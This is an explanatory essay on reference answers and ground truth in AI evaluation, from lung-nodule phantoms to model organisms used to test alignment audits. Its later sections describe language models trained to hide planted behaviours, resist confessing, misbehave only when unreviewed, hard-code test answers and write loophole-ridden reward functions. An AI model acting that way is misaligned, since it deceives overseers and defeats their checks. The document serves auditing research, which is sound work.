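# Kinds of ground truth for evaluating AI when the correct answer is not independently known

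## What a reference answer is and when the correct one is unknown

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually means running it on a set of cases and comparing its outputs with answers from another source. The comparison yields a score, such as the percentage of cases where the output and the answer agree. This is simple when the correct answers are available, but often they are not. For example, a hospital may want to know how well an AI system finds tumours in a thousand lung scans. Nobody can say for certain which of the small shadows in the scans are tumours, but the hospital must still compare the system's marks with some set of answers.

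The *target* is the fact or quantity that the evaluation is about in the real cases of interest. In this example, it is whether and where the hospital's patients have tumours. The *reference answer* is the answer the evaluator scores an output against, whether or not it is correct. It could be a radiologist's outline on the image, a laboratory report or a guess. *Ground truth* is a reference answer that the evaluation treats as correct, although it may not match the target.

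Two published definitions of ground truth do not require it to be correct. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines it as the "value of the target variable for a particular item of labelled input data", and a note adds that this value need not correspond to the real-world one. The "target variable" here is the quantity a system predicts, as recorded in the dataset, so it is narrower than the target in the sense above. *Ground truth*, an entry by Moore and Toumpanakis in the radiology encyclopedia Radiopaedia, describes it as data that people assume to be correct.

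Woodhouse (2021), *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, quotes the 1994 international standard on measurement accuracy, which acknowledges that a true value may be impossible to know exactly and uses the more careful term "accepted reference value" instead. A laboratory can get this value from a reference material, from a second method of measurement, or by preparing a sample whose contents it knows. Woodhouse considers "ground truth" a colloquial name for the accepted reference value, and a harmful one because it primes students to believe that the measurement on the ground must be right.

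### From the ground to the dataset

The expression "ground truth", in the sense of a fundamental truth, dates back at least to a poem of 1833. The technical sense seems to come from aerial reconnaissance. Woodhouse found it in three documents from early 1964 in the archives of the US Central Intelligence Agency. A footnote in one defines it as determining the actual state of the surface in support of airborne sensors. Another uses it to include hourly weather reports for the 24 hours before the flight, photographs of the target, airport logs and an analysis of every exposed material in the area. Civilian scientists were using the term by 1965.

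The agricultural paper from NASA's *Earth Resources Program Ground Truth Session*, a working session held in Houston in November 1967, describes crews with radios and instruments measuring crops and soil while an aircraft passed overhead. Even here, the ground instruments and the aircraft's scanner did not measure quite the same thing, because the scanner averaged over the plants and the bare soil between the rows, which an instrument on the ground could not do. The team therefore calibrated on uniform surfaces: a highway, a reservoir, and 25-by-30-foot plywood panels painted white and grey.

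Four years later Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, told a United Nations panel that the term "ground truth" had already "fallen into disfavor". Collectors made errors, so some ground truth was false. There were so many variables that people wondered what the truth of the situation was. Some of the "ground" data also came from aerial photographs. When Hoffer's own group studied water temperature, a two-hour gap between the reading at a lake's surface and the overflight was critical. Hoffer preferred the term "surface observations".

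The term "ground truth" reached machine learning partly through satellite images. In a supervised classification, a person labels sample areas with categories such as wheat, forest or water, and a program sorts the remaining pixels by their resemblance to the samples. Joyce (1978), in *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information for a Supervised Approach*, set out how to collect such labels for images from NASA's Landsat satellites. Ground truth was now used to train programs as well as to check instruments. Tollmann (2024), in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture*, notes that the procedures called for at least three sample sites per type of land cover, and mentions a 1977 publication whose ground truth was an original image rather than observations made on the ground.

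In machine learning, ground truth now means the set of expected output values used to train and test a model, however they were obtained, according to *Ground truth to fake geographies* (Gil-Fournier and Parikka, 2020). *Groundwork for AI* (Jaton, 2023) uses the plural, ground truths, for benchmark datasets that pair input data with output targets. Woodhouse counted about 6,088 remote-sensing articles since 1965 with the term in the title, abstract or keywords, and 22,302 in computer science and engineering. Remote-sensing specialists now claim less for the term. The *Ground Truth* glossary entry from CEOS, the committee through which space agencies coordinate their Earth-observing satellites, calls it another measurement of the phenomenon, and not necessarily a truer one.

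For *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, Offenhuber (2025) interviewed machine-learning experts, read the recent literature and found three meanings of "ground truth". Some researchers mean the best available check against the outside world. Others mean the labels that labellers assigned, with no claim about the world. A third group rejects the single standard and treats disagreement among labellers as information. A reader who mistakes a set of labels for a check against the outside world will overestimate what the score shows.

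### When the correct answer is missing

An AI system being tested is not given the answers, whether or not the evaluator knows them. In the easiest case, such as a benchmark of school arithmetic, the evaluator knows the answers and withholds them. Such tests can go wrong, for instance if the answers leak into the training data, but the evaluator still knows the right answers.

The difficulty starts when a correct answer exists but nobody observed it. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, give an example from a project to catalogue fresh impact craters on Mars. The project counted a crater as fresh only if an earlier image showed the spot without it and a later one showed it there. Every crater formed at a definite time, but without an earlier image the project could not tell how recently, so some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh". A widely used mushroom dataset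 has the same problem, less visibly. Its labels come from a field guide, and whoever prepared them put all mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class without recording which ones they were. A model that correctly calls one of these mushrooms edible is therefore marked wrong.

Sometimes an accurate method exists but is too expensive to use. *Systematic benchmarking of omics computational tools* (Mangul, Martin and colleagues, 2019) cites Sanger sequencing, a highly accurate way of reading DNA that at the time cost about 250 times as much per read as less accurate platforms. The line between an unobserved answer and one that is impractical to obtain is not sharp. No ethics committee would let a surgeon remove and examine the tissue behind every shadow on every lung scan, though it could be done in principle.

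There may also be no single correct answer. Whether a sentence is positive or neutral in tone can depend on the reader's culture, and two careful annotators may differ without either being wrong, though a majority vote will still produce a label. The answer also depends on the choice of categories, even for a physical question such as what the surface of Mars consists of. Högberg and colleagues describe a model that sorted Martian terrain into 14 types with 74% accuracy. Its developers then assigned the same pixels to five coarser classes and trained a new classifier, which reached 92%. Which set of classes is right depends on what the map is for.

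### Four kinds of reference for one tumour detector

When nobody has observed the correct answer or can afford to obtain it, the evaluator has to create, compute or infer one, or use a partial answer. Where no single correct answer exists, the same methods still produce a label, but it is less clear what the label represents. Each kind of reference answer depends on a *transfer assumption*, which is what must be true for a score against the reference to be informative about the target. The example throughout is an AI that looks for lung tumours in CT scans, which are cross-sectional images built from X-rays.

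A *constructed reference* is an answer that the evaluator knows from having created the fact in a real system or in real material. To test the detection of lung nodules, which are small growths that may or may not be cancer, an evaluator can put artificial ones in a phantom, a model chest with ribs, heart and vessels whose X-ray properties approximate those of tissue. *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* describes a test with 28 artificial nodules, 3 to 20 mm across. A randomisation program chose how many went into the phantom each time, from one to five, and where. *Will I change nodule management recommendations if I change my CAD system?* reports a larger test, with 326 nodules of known volume in 59 arrangements of zero to eight nodules each. Any mark on an empty phantom is a false alarm.

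The answer counts as known because the experimenters chose each nodule and where to put it. The transfer assumption is that the detector succeeds and fails on artificial nodules in a model chest much as it does on tumours in patients. There is reason to doubt this. *Towards a more realistic anthropomorphic chest phantom using 3D‐printed and cork‐integrated components* repeats the criticism that commercial chest phantoms misrepresent the geometry and structure of lung tissue. A detector that mistakes branching vessels for nodules in patients may not make that error in a phantom whose vessels are too simple. Some researchers therefore insert artificial nodules into real patients' scans. The background is then real, but the evaluator knows only about the inserted nodules. If an AI found a natural tumour that everyone had missed in the original scan, the evaluator would count it as a false alarm.

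A *simulated reference* is an answer computed within the same model that generates the data, without a physical object. For example, one program holds a digital anatomy with a tumour of chosen size and position, and another computes the image a given scanner would produce. The evaluator knows the tumour's outline exactly because it is an input to the calculation. *Development, validation, and simplification of a scanner-specific CT simulator* notes that physical phantoms represent human anatomy poorly and patient images lack quantitative ground truth, whereas digital models of humans provide it. In breast imaging, *A virtual imaging study of microcalcification detection performance in digital breast tomosynthesis* describes "virtual imaging trials", in which a digital twin replaces the patient and a simulated device replaces the scanner. The guide *Phantom studies in medical imaging (PSMI)*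 adds that computational phantoms are perfectly repeatable and permit studies that would be unethical on people.

The transfer assumption requires more here than it does for a physical phantom, which is imaged with a real scanner. The simulated anatomy and scanner physics must both be accurate in every respect that affects the detector's errors. Researchers can test part of this assumption by changing the model and checking whether the result changes. *Examining the Influence of Digital Phantom Models in Virtual Imaging Trials* does this by changing the type of digital breast. Several earlier studies had each used only one type.

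Evaluators who want to test on real patients must usually accept less certainty about the correct answer. A *corroborated reference* is an answer inferred from several imperfect sources. For example, several radiologists read each scan separately, and the evaluator combines their marks with a later scan and a laboratory test. None of these sources is good enough alone. Radiologists disagree, and one radiologist may judge the same image differently on a second reading. The answer counts as known because people and tests that reach it separately are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

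The transfer assumption requires that the sources' mistakes not cluster on the same patients, or on the patients the AI gets wrong, unless the evaluator knows how much they do. *Shared errors* are mistakes that two sources make on the same cases more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. For example, if a tumour is too faint for the scanner to register, every radiologist on the panel will miss it, and so will the AI.

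The remaining option is a *partial reference*, which consists of correct answers for only some cases, or of only some properties of the correct answer. Suppose doctors take a tissue sample (a biopsy) only from patients whose scans look suspicious, and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. The pathologist's finding counts as the known answer for these patients, and there is no known answer for the rest. The transfer assumption is that the AI does about as well on the patients without a biopsy, or that the evaluator knows enough about how the doctors chose patients to adjust for the difference. Without that adjustment, the score overstates the AI's performance, because the count of tumours it missed leaves out those that raised no suspicion. An evaluator who doesn't know where a tumour is may still know some properties of the correct answer, such as that the tumour lies inside the body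 and that turning the image upside down should not make it disappear.

Phantoms and simulations give almost perfect answers, but about artificial cases that nobody is interested in for their own sake. Panels and biopsies give answers about real patients, but those answers can be uncertain or incomplete.

### Two other classifications

Mangul and colleagues reviewed 25 studies, published between 2011 and 2017, that compared software for analysing genomes and other large biological datasets. They list eight techniques for preparing a "gold standard", biology's usual name for ground truth. They distinguish the techniques by what the laboratory does, whereas the four kinds above are distinguished by why an evaluator may treat the answer as correct. Most of the eight techniques fit into one of the four kinds.

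| Technique in Mangul and colleagues | Main limit they give | Kind of reference |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted technology (Sanger sequencing) | High cost, does not scale | Partial: only the samples one can afford |
| Alternative technology | Not necessarily more accurate | None of the four: one imperfect source |
| Multiple ordinary technologies | Disagreements leave gaps | Corroborated, and partial where sources disagree |
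| Mock community (a mixture of known microbes) | Artificial, with few species | Constructed |
| Expert manual evaluation | Does not scale, no formal procedure | Corroborated if several experts judge each case |
| Curated database | Incomplete | Corroborated and partial |
| Curated software input | Real inputs usually contain errors | Constructed |
| Computational simulation | Less complex than real data | Simulated |

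Alternative technology fits poorly because it provides a single imperfect measurement, without the corroboration that a corroborated reference has. For example, biologists widely treat qPCR, a method of measuring gene activity, as the gold standard, but it deviates by roughly 5–10% across various genes. Eight of the 25 studies relied on an alternative technology, as many as relied on simulation.

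The Genome in a Bottle Consortium built a reference list of genetic variants by arbitrating among the results of five sequencing technologies, seven programs for placing DNA fragments and three for calling variants. Combining them reduced false positives, but disagreement between the technologies can leave real variants off the list, and a program that finds one of those variants then looks wrong.

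Mangul and colleagues hold that simulated data can complement experimental data but never replace it. This advice is hard to follow in a field like read alignment (matching DNA fragments to their place in the genome), where no experimental gold standard is feasible and every study they surveyed used simulation. Still, their view has support from software that infers evolutionary relationships, where there is also no experimental standard and different benchmarking studies have reached opposite conclusions, so at least one of those studies must have relied on a transfer assumption that failed.

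Högberg and colleagues, who argue that every ground truth is a human construction, sort ground truths by where the label comes from. Their four "construction sites" are direct measurement of a natural phenomenon, interpretation by experts, consensus from a crowd, and synthetic data or simulations. This suits their purpose of showing where people made choices, but for interpreting a score, it groups some references that behave differently and separates some that behave alike. Artificial nodules in real lung scans share a site with wholly generated data, although only the generated data requires a model of the entire patient. Experts and crowds have separate sites, although a panel of five radiologists and a pool of fifty online workers both depend on their members not making the same errors. Direct measurement doesn't always fall under the same one of this report's four kinds. The Martian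 crater catalogue is a partial reference, while a single sensor reading is as weak a reference as a single alternative technology.

### Two sets of errors in one score

Suppose an AI judges whether each of 1,000 scans shows a tumour and is right on 950 of them. The reference is also right on 950. The evaluator doesn't know which of the AI's or the reference's answers are wrong, and counts how often the two agree. Because there are only two possible answers, they agree on a scan when both are right and also when both are wrong.

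If the errors are independent, both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of scans and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Measured agreement is 90.5%. If the AI's 50 errors fall on the same 50 scans as the reference's, agreement is 100%. If the errors never coincide, there are 100 disagreements and agreement is 90%. The AI is exactly as good in each case. Writing *a* for the AI's error rate, *r* for the reference's and *b* for the share of scans on which both are wrong,

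agreement = 1 − *a* − *r* + 2*b*

and only the left-hand side is on view. (With four possible answers in place of two, both can be wrong in different ways, and independent errors spread evenly over the wrong answers give 90.3%.)

In practice the evaluator has to infer the AI's accuracy from its agreement with the reference. Suppose that on a set of yes-or-no items agreement is 90.5%, and the evaluator knows that the reference is right 95% of the time. The AI's accuracy could be anywhere from 85.5%, if it repeats every error in the reference, to 95.5%, if it repeats none. On such items, agreement and accuracy can never differ by more than the reference's error rate, because an item counts differently toward the two only when the reference is wrong.

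A five-point error in the reference matters little when one detector scores 70% and another 90%, but it can reverse the ranking when scores are close to 100%. Against this reference, a perfect AI scores 95%, while an AI that reproduces all the reference's mistakes scores 100% despite being right only 95% of the time. The second AI is plausible because developers often train systems on labels from the same sort of readers who supply the reference.

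When tumours are rare, an AI can also agree with the reference on most scans yet appear to miss most of the tumours. Foody's *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* uses simulations of realistic remote-sensing scenarios to show that errors in the ground data can make apparent accuracy differ greatly from reality, and examines how the abundance of each class affects the result. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 scans contain a tumour, and the reference is wrong on 5% of the scans with tumours and 5% of those without. It then marks 19 of the 20 scans with tumours and wrongly marks 49 of the 980 healthy scans, for a total of 68. A perfect AI marks only the 20 scans with tumours. It agrees with the reference on 950 scans, but when scored against the reference, it appears to have found only 19 of 68 tumours, or 28%.

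## Planting a known behaviour in a model

Developers audit large language models for unintended behaviour before release. These audits are difficult to grade because nobody has a full list of what the model does, so an auditor who reports nothing may have missed something. To test an auditing method, researchers can deliberately train a model to have a particular behaviour and see whether an auditor who doesn't know what it is can find it. A model trained for this purpose is called a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of other species.

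The planted behaviour is a constructed reference, like the artificial nodules in a phantom chest. The transfer assumption is that a method finds planted behaviours about as well as it finds behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training.

The simplest model organisms are trained to hint at a secret word. Researchers *fine-tune* a model (continue its training on a small new dataset) until it gives hints about a word such as "blue" but never writes it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used models like these to test activation oracles, which are language models trained to take another model's *activations* (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) and describe them in words. Each oracle was tested on 6,000 samples, which combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the secret-word model and three questions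 for the oracle. The secret-word model never writes the word, so a correct answer can only come from the activations, and a program can grade it by matching words.

The four oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples. Every oracle did better when it had to choose from the list of 20 words than when it could answer freely, and accuracy sometimes doubled or more. Most of the behaviours that worry auditors don't fit into one word, and these are more complicated to plant and to grade.

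### How AuditBench plants a behaviour and scores the auditor

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 model organisms and an AI agent to audit them. They first chose 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in a particular context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. For the main experiments, they started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model, and trained it to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4.

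The team planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, another AI model acted as PRISM-4 with the behaviour and produced 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. The team added 3,000 ordinary conversations, so that the model would behave normally on most inputs, and trained it on all 6,000. In the second, the team trained a model on 40,000 generated documents instead of demonstrations. The documents were about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. A model trained on them shows the behaviour when its instructions identify it as PRISM-4.

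After this training, the models often admitted the behaviour when asked, which would make the audit trivial. The team therefore built an automated attack to extract confessions and had a language model rewrite each one to remove the admission. Half of the models trained on the rewritten replies alone. The other half trained with a method called KTO, which also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The KTO models confessed less. Training for both groups continued to include demonstrations of the behaviour, so that the models would hide it without losing it. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting and two ways of concealing them gave 56 models. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) has since repeated the planting and concealment stages for four behaviours, using only documents to plant them.

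The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chatted with the model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then wrote ten predictions. An *LLM judge*, a language model used to grade another system's outputs, compared them with the true description and recorded a success if any matched. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used an auxiliary model to write many varied text fragments, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format. The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, and in 22.2% on models trained on transcripts with KTO.

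The reference answer is exact, but the judge's decision about whether a free-text prediction matches it is not. The scoring rule also gives full marks to an auditor that makes nine false accusations and one correct one. The score therefore measures how often an auditor finds the planted behaviour, but gives little indication of whether its report is reliable.

### Checking that the behaviour is there

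If the planting fails, an auditor who correctly finds nothing is marked wrong, so researchers must check that the finished model shows the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and had an LLM judge score the responses. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than Llama did without the added training.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, set a higher bar. They wanted AuditBench models as a clean test for a new auditing method, and they preregistered their criteria, which means that they fixed them in advance. A model had to meet two of them:

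- On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, it must show the behaviour more than 50% of the time.
- The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its rate and the rate of the original model must be above 20 percentage points.

Of 13 organisms built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, with transcripts and KTO, seven passed screening: opposition to AI regulation, concern for animal welfare, optimism towards Anthropic researchers, invented citations, emotional bonding, defending the dignity of objects, and hard-coding the answers to programming tests. The six that failed were flattery, deference to users, self-promotion, the Russian loyalty, hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data, and writing reward functions with loopholes.

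A model can fail this check even if the training had an effect. Suppose a planted model shows a behaviour in 60 of 100 responses and the original model in 30 of 100. The difference is 30 points, but its 95% interval runs from about 17 to 43, so the model fails the second criterion. With 400 responses from each model and the same rates, the interval starts at about 23 and the model passes. A subtle behaviour that appears in 40% of the planted model's responses and none of the original's fails the first criterion, although the planting clearly worked. The check also provides no direct evidence about the 56 Llama models behind AuditBench's main results, but it does show that a missed behaviour is hard to interpret until somebody has measured how often the model shows it.

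The original model's rate of the planted behaviour matters because it is seldom zero. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion. One of their two original models already did this in 20.7% of its answers to military prompts.

A planted behaviour should also be absent from unrelated conversations. If a model brings up submarines in every conversation, the auditor's task becomes trivial. Szablewski and colleagues tested for this with 1,000 unrelated prompts per model. The planted behaviour appeared in 0.14% of responses on average, and in at most 1.0% for any model in their main comparison.

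### Checking that nothing else came with it

Training can also plant behaviours by mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts of their agent's investigations for behaviours they had not intended, and found one they could reproduce. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the model continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. Almost all of these cases came from models trained with KTO. The cause was a bug in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply.

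The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. In a targeted test of the worst-affected model, the share of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and inspection showed that the remaining cases were false alarms. In further checks, three retrained models kept 95.4% of the original model's performance at following instructions, but they sometimes made up facts, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4, or wandered off topic.

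No such check can be complete, since it covers only the prompts that somebody tried. The original model may also have odd behaviours that the team didn't remove. An agent that reports one of these is correct but gets no credit.

### Traces of the training itself

A planted behaviour can be present, appear only in its intended context and have no side effects, yet still be much easier to find than a natural one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), using 33 model organisms made from seven models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others included models that hid a secret word and models trained on bad advice.

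The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each model before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. They then decoded this average difference into words and also added it to the model's activations to see how its writing changed. Both methods revealed the planted topic, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the decoded words included "culinary", and the altered model began to write cake recipes.

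To score this, they gave the results to an AI agent and graded its description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. An agent that could also send five prompts identified the broad objective (a grade of at least 2) for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent earned a grade of at least 4 for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the second. The method is therefore much better at identifying the topic of the training than its details.

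Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting in which a model trained on examples that all share a theme can reduce its training error by representing that theme all the time. They tested this by replacing the component of the activations that carried the theme with the original model's values. Predictions became worse on the training documents for all three models tested, but improved on ordinary text for two of them. Broad training, like that used to turn a raw language model into a chat assistant, left few or no traces.

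A high score on narrowly trained model organisms may therefore show only that a method can detect narrow training. Similarly, a nodule detector might score well on a phantom because the artificial nodules have sharper edges than any real tumour. AuditBench partly fits this explanation. Tools that examine the model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker concealment training. On models given the stronger concealment training, KTO, the tools lowered the success rate by just under four percentage points, whichever way the team had planted the behaviour.

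### Equal behaviour, unequal detection

AuditBench can't show that the training method alone made some models harder to audit, because the models may also differ in how strongly they show the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues removed most of this difference. They took two small models of about one billion parameters each and planted three harmless behaviours: false facts about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, and the fixation on submarines.

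They used seven training methods. The first three were training on transcripts, training on synthetic documents, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Another three repeated these with unrelated data mixed in. The seventh built the behaviour into the model's original preference-training stage instead of adding it afterwards, to approximate how a behaviour might arise in real development. The released set has 61 models, including repeats with different data.

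For each behaviour, the team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models showed it about equally often. On new test prompts, nearly all the models showed the behaviour at a rate within six percentage points of that of the model from the seventh method. The team then applied four techniques for reading a model's internals.

Detection still varied widely. The seventh method gave the lowest or second-lowest scores on two of the four techniques for nearly every behaviour and both starting models, but otherwise the ranking of the methods changed from case to case. Retraining with the data in a different order made little difference for the one behaviour tested, so chance in the training is unlikely to explain the variation.

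The team also trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of planted or specially prompted models, always starting the student from a different model than its teacher. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of cases for directly trained models, but in only 16.3% for students of trained models and 5.6% for students of DPO-trained models. A possible reason is that the original training text has an unnatural style, which students don't pick up because they are trained only on the teacher's ordinary replies.

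Models can be matched on how often they show a planted behaviour without showing it often. The baking models stated the false facts in roughly 23% to 32% of relevant answers, and the Italian-food models showed their preference in 9% to 15%, so neither group would have passed Kane and colleagues' 50% criterion. They are still useful for comparing training methods, because the comparison needs equal rates rather than high ones. The larger limitation is that these are small models with harmless habits, and results could differ for a model that conceals something dangerous.

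### Training a more realistic organism

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that a model organism should show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and have reasoning and activations that look natural, which they measure by comparison with the original model. They re-examined two earlier sets of organisms, one of them from *The Model Organism Lottery*, and found that some models were damaged in ways the behaviour rate didn't reveal. Two of the baking models stated their false facts equally often, but in ordinary chat one replied normally while the other repeated itself.

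Damage can also make a behaviour harder to find. Across 19 of these models, those with better general knowledge tended to show their behaviour more clearly when the researchers decoded their activations into words (a rank correlation of 0.76). So an interpretability method may fail on a model organism because the training damaged the model, just as it may succeed because the training left obvious traces.

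Wang and colleagues then built their own model organisms from Llama 3.1 8B, with three biases in answering medical questions. One model favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis whenever the patient is a woman. They make three recommendations based on these experiments.

They prefer DPO to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate target answers. At an acceptable rate of biased answers, the DPO models kept more of the original model's medical accuracy for all three biases.

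They advise against mixing in general chat data without a specific reason. In all six comparisons, it made the model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original's, because the model picked up the chat data's formatting and style. Minder and colleagues instead recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. In their experiments, adding one unrelated sample for every ten training samples reduced the traces considerably, though it sometimes weakened the planted belief as well. Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behaviour constant and used activation oracles to compare eight pairs of models. Mixing made detection harder in two pairs, easier in two and about the same in four. Part of the benefit that Minder and colleagues saw may have come from weaker planting, but the studies also used different detection techniques and different data. The medical models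 did not need mixing, since their activations hardly revealed the bias even without it.

The third recommendation is to merge the trained model back towards the original by averaging their weights:

merged weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

This is the fully trained model at *q* = 1 and the original model at *q* = 0. For one model with an age bias, reducing *q* to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers at around 75%, but moved its medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning back towards the original's. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too rare to count as planted.

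Wang and colleagues warn that their criteria are only proxies for realism and, by Goodhart's law, may stop tracking it once people optimise for them. Merging shows how this could happen. Every criterion except the planted behaviour measures similarity to the original model, so the original gets a perfect score on these criteria, and moving an organism towards it tends to improve the organism's score. But a model that acquired a bias during its original training has no unbiased original to resemble, and nobody knows whether merging makes an organism more like such a model.

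The link between their criteria and detection is also a correlation, and its direction varies. Among models with the race bias, the activations of those with better medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, but among models with the gender bias, the activations of those with better chat quality revealed less.

### When planting one behaviour produces another

The correct answer is sometimes unclear. Six of the models that Minder and colleagues studied came from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on bad advice about one narrow subject makes it misbehave much more generally. The subjects were medicine, extreme sports and financial risk. Suppose one auditor reports that a model was trained on risky financial advice, and another that it gives harmful answers on many subjects. Both are right, although the experimenter planted only the financial advice.

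Minder and colleagues graded such reports on a scale that gave 2 out of 5 for identifying either the subject or the bad advice. The highest grade required identifying both the exact training data and the general misalignment. This is a sensible compromise, but it combines what the researchers trained the model on with how the finished model behaves. They know the training data exactly because they chose it, but they have to measure the behaviour with a limited set of prompts and usually an LLM judge. The behaviour matters more for deciding whether to release the model, even though it is known with less certainty.

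It would be better to score the two separately. For the behaviour, the correct answer should be what the finished model does, including anything the experimenter didn't intend. The planted behaviour is then only one item on a list that nobody can complete. For example, before the AuditBench team found a bug in their data, an agent that reported invented user messages would have described the model correctly and received no credit. Evaluators can use the reference to tell that an auditor missed the planted behaviour, but they have to check the model before they can call an unexpected report false. Artificial nodules in real patients' scans raise the same problem.

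### What planted behaviours are still good for

When researchers know the right answer, they can detect a method that only seems to work. One tool in AuditBench alters a model's activations to make it more honest. Models altered in this way often confess, which would look like success in an audit of an ordinary model. Because Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they had planted, they could see that many of these confessions described faults the models didn't have. The auditing agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

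Planting also allows controlled comparisons, which nobody could construct from a released model with an unknown history. Kane and colleagues made five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. In each pair, one model misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers, for example by ignoring a danger that the user had mentioned. The other was trained on the same kinds of prompts, but always with good answers. Ten standard attempts to make the models reveal the behaviour gave indistinguishable results within each pair. When the researchers briefly fine-tuned each model on open examples of the behaviour, updating only 5% of its parameters, the model that already had the hidden behaviour learned it faster in every pair.

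The same method distinguished the original Qwen3-14B from all seven AuditBench models that passed the behaviour check. This result is weaker because the original model hadn't gone through the extra training, so the difference could partly reflect fine-tuning in general, and because the check had already excluded the models whose behaviour was least clear. Kane and colleagues, who also tried the method on behaviours that nobody had planted, did not establish its false-positive and false-negative rates.

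Another advantage is that an agent can repeat an audit. Human auditors can't investigate the same model again once they know the answer, but Sheshadri and colleagues could run a fresh copy of their agent 16 times for each model and tool. They could therefore compare tools under the same conditions, though the comparison may hold only for one kind of training. On AuditBench's hardest models, those trained on transcripts with KTO, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training methods comes closest to the difficulty of auditing future models, and they advise testing each tool on many types of model.

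## Editing inputs so that the correct response is known

Evaluators use model organisms to test methods for examining models. To test a system that reads documents or analyses data, they can alter its inputs instead of the system itself. The alteration is also a constructed reference, because the evaluator knows what changed.

Some evaluators add an item to an input, such as an artificial nodule in a real patient's scan, and check whether the system finds it or reacts to it. This mostly tests detection. Others test whether the system's answer depends on the evidence by changing the evidence so that a different answer becomes correct, then checking whether the system's answer changes too.

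### Adding a known item

Microbiologists test software for identifying microbes on *mock communities*, which *mockrobiota* (Bokulich, Rideout and colleagues, 2016) defines as mixtures of known microbial strains. A laboratory grows the strains separately, combines them in precise ratios, then extracts and sequences the DNA as it would for a natural sample. The software must identify the species present and their proportions. The data contain real sequencing errors, whereas computer-generated data contain only the errors that somebody modelled. However, the 11 communities in the original mockrobiota collection had only 12 to 67 strains each, so a method tuned on them may not work well on a natural community.

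The contents of a mixed sample can also differ from its recipe. Singer, Andreopoulos and colleagues (2016), in *Next generation sequencing data of a defined microbial mock community*, pooled measured amounts of DNA from 26 strains. For one strain, *Thermobacillus composti*, the share of sequences did not match the amount they had added, probably because of contamination. Software that correctly described this sample would give results that don't match the recipe.

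Sometimes the evaluator constructs only part of the answer. *Enhancing inference of differential gene expression in metatranscriptomes from human microbial communities* (Lee, McNulty and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for detecting which genes a microbe turns up or down inside a community. The researchers grew one gut bacterium on two different sugars and mixed it with *E. coli* in fixed ratios. They knew the ratios because they chose them, but they had to infer which genes differed in expression by applying an established method to pure cultures of the bacterium.

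Evaluators can plant errors in text. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main outcome. The best AI reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

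These figures measure *recall*, the share of planted errors that a system finds, but not *precision*, the share of its complaints that are justified. The best reviewer made 512 comments, and a comment that matches no planted error may have found a natural fault, as with artificial nodules in real scans. In some fields, evaluators can avoid this problem. For *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) paired buggy and correct versions of 114 pieces of code for digital circuits and ran tests to confirm which was which. Twelve language models, reviewing one version at a time, accepted buggy code in 59 of 1,368 cases and rejected correct code in 325 of 1,368, an error that recall does not measure.

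### Planting a cue to test stated reasoning

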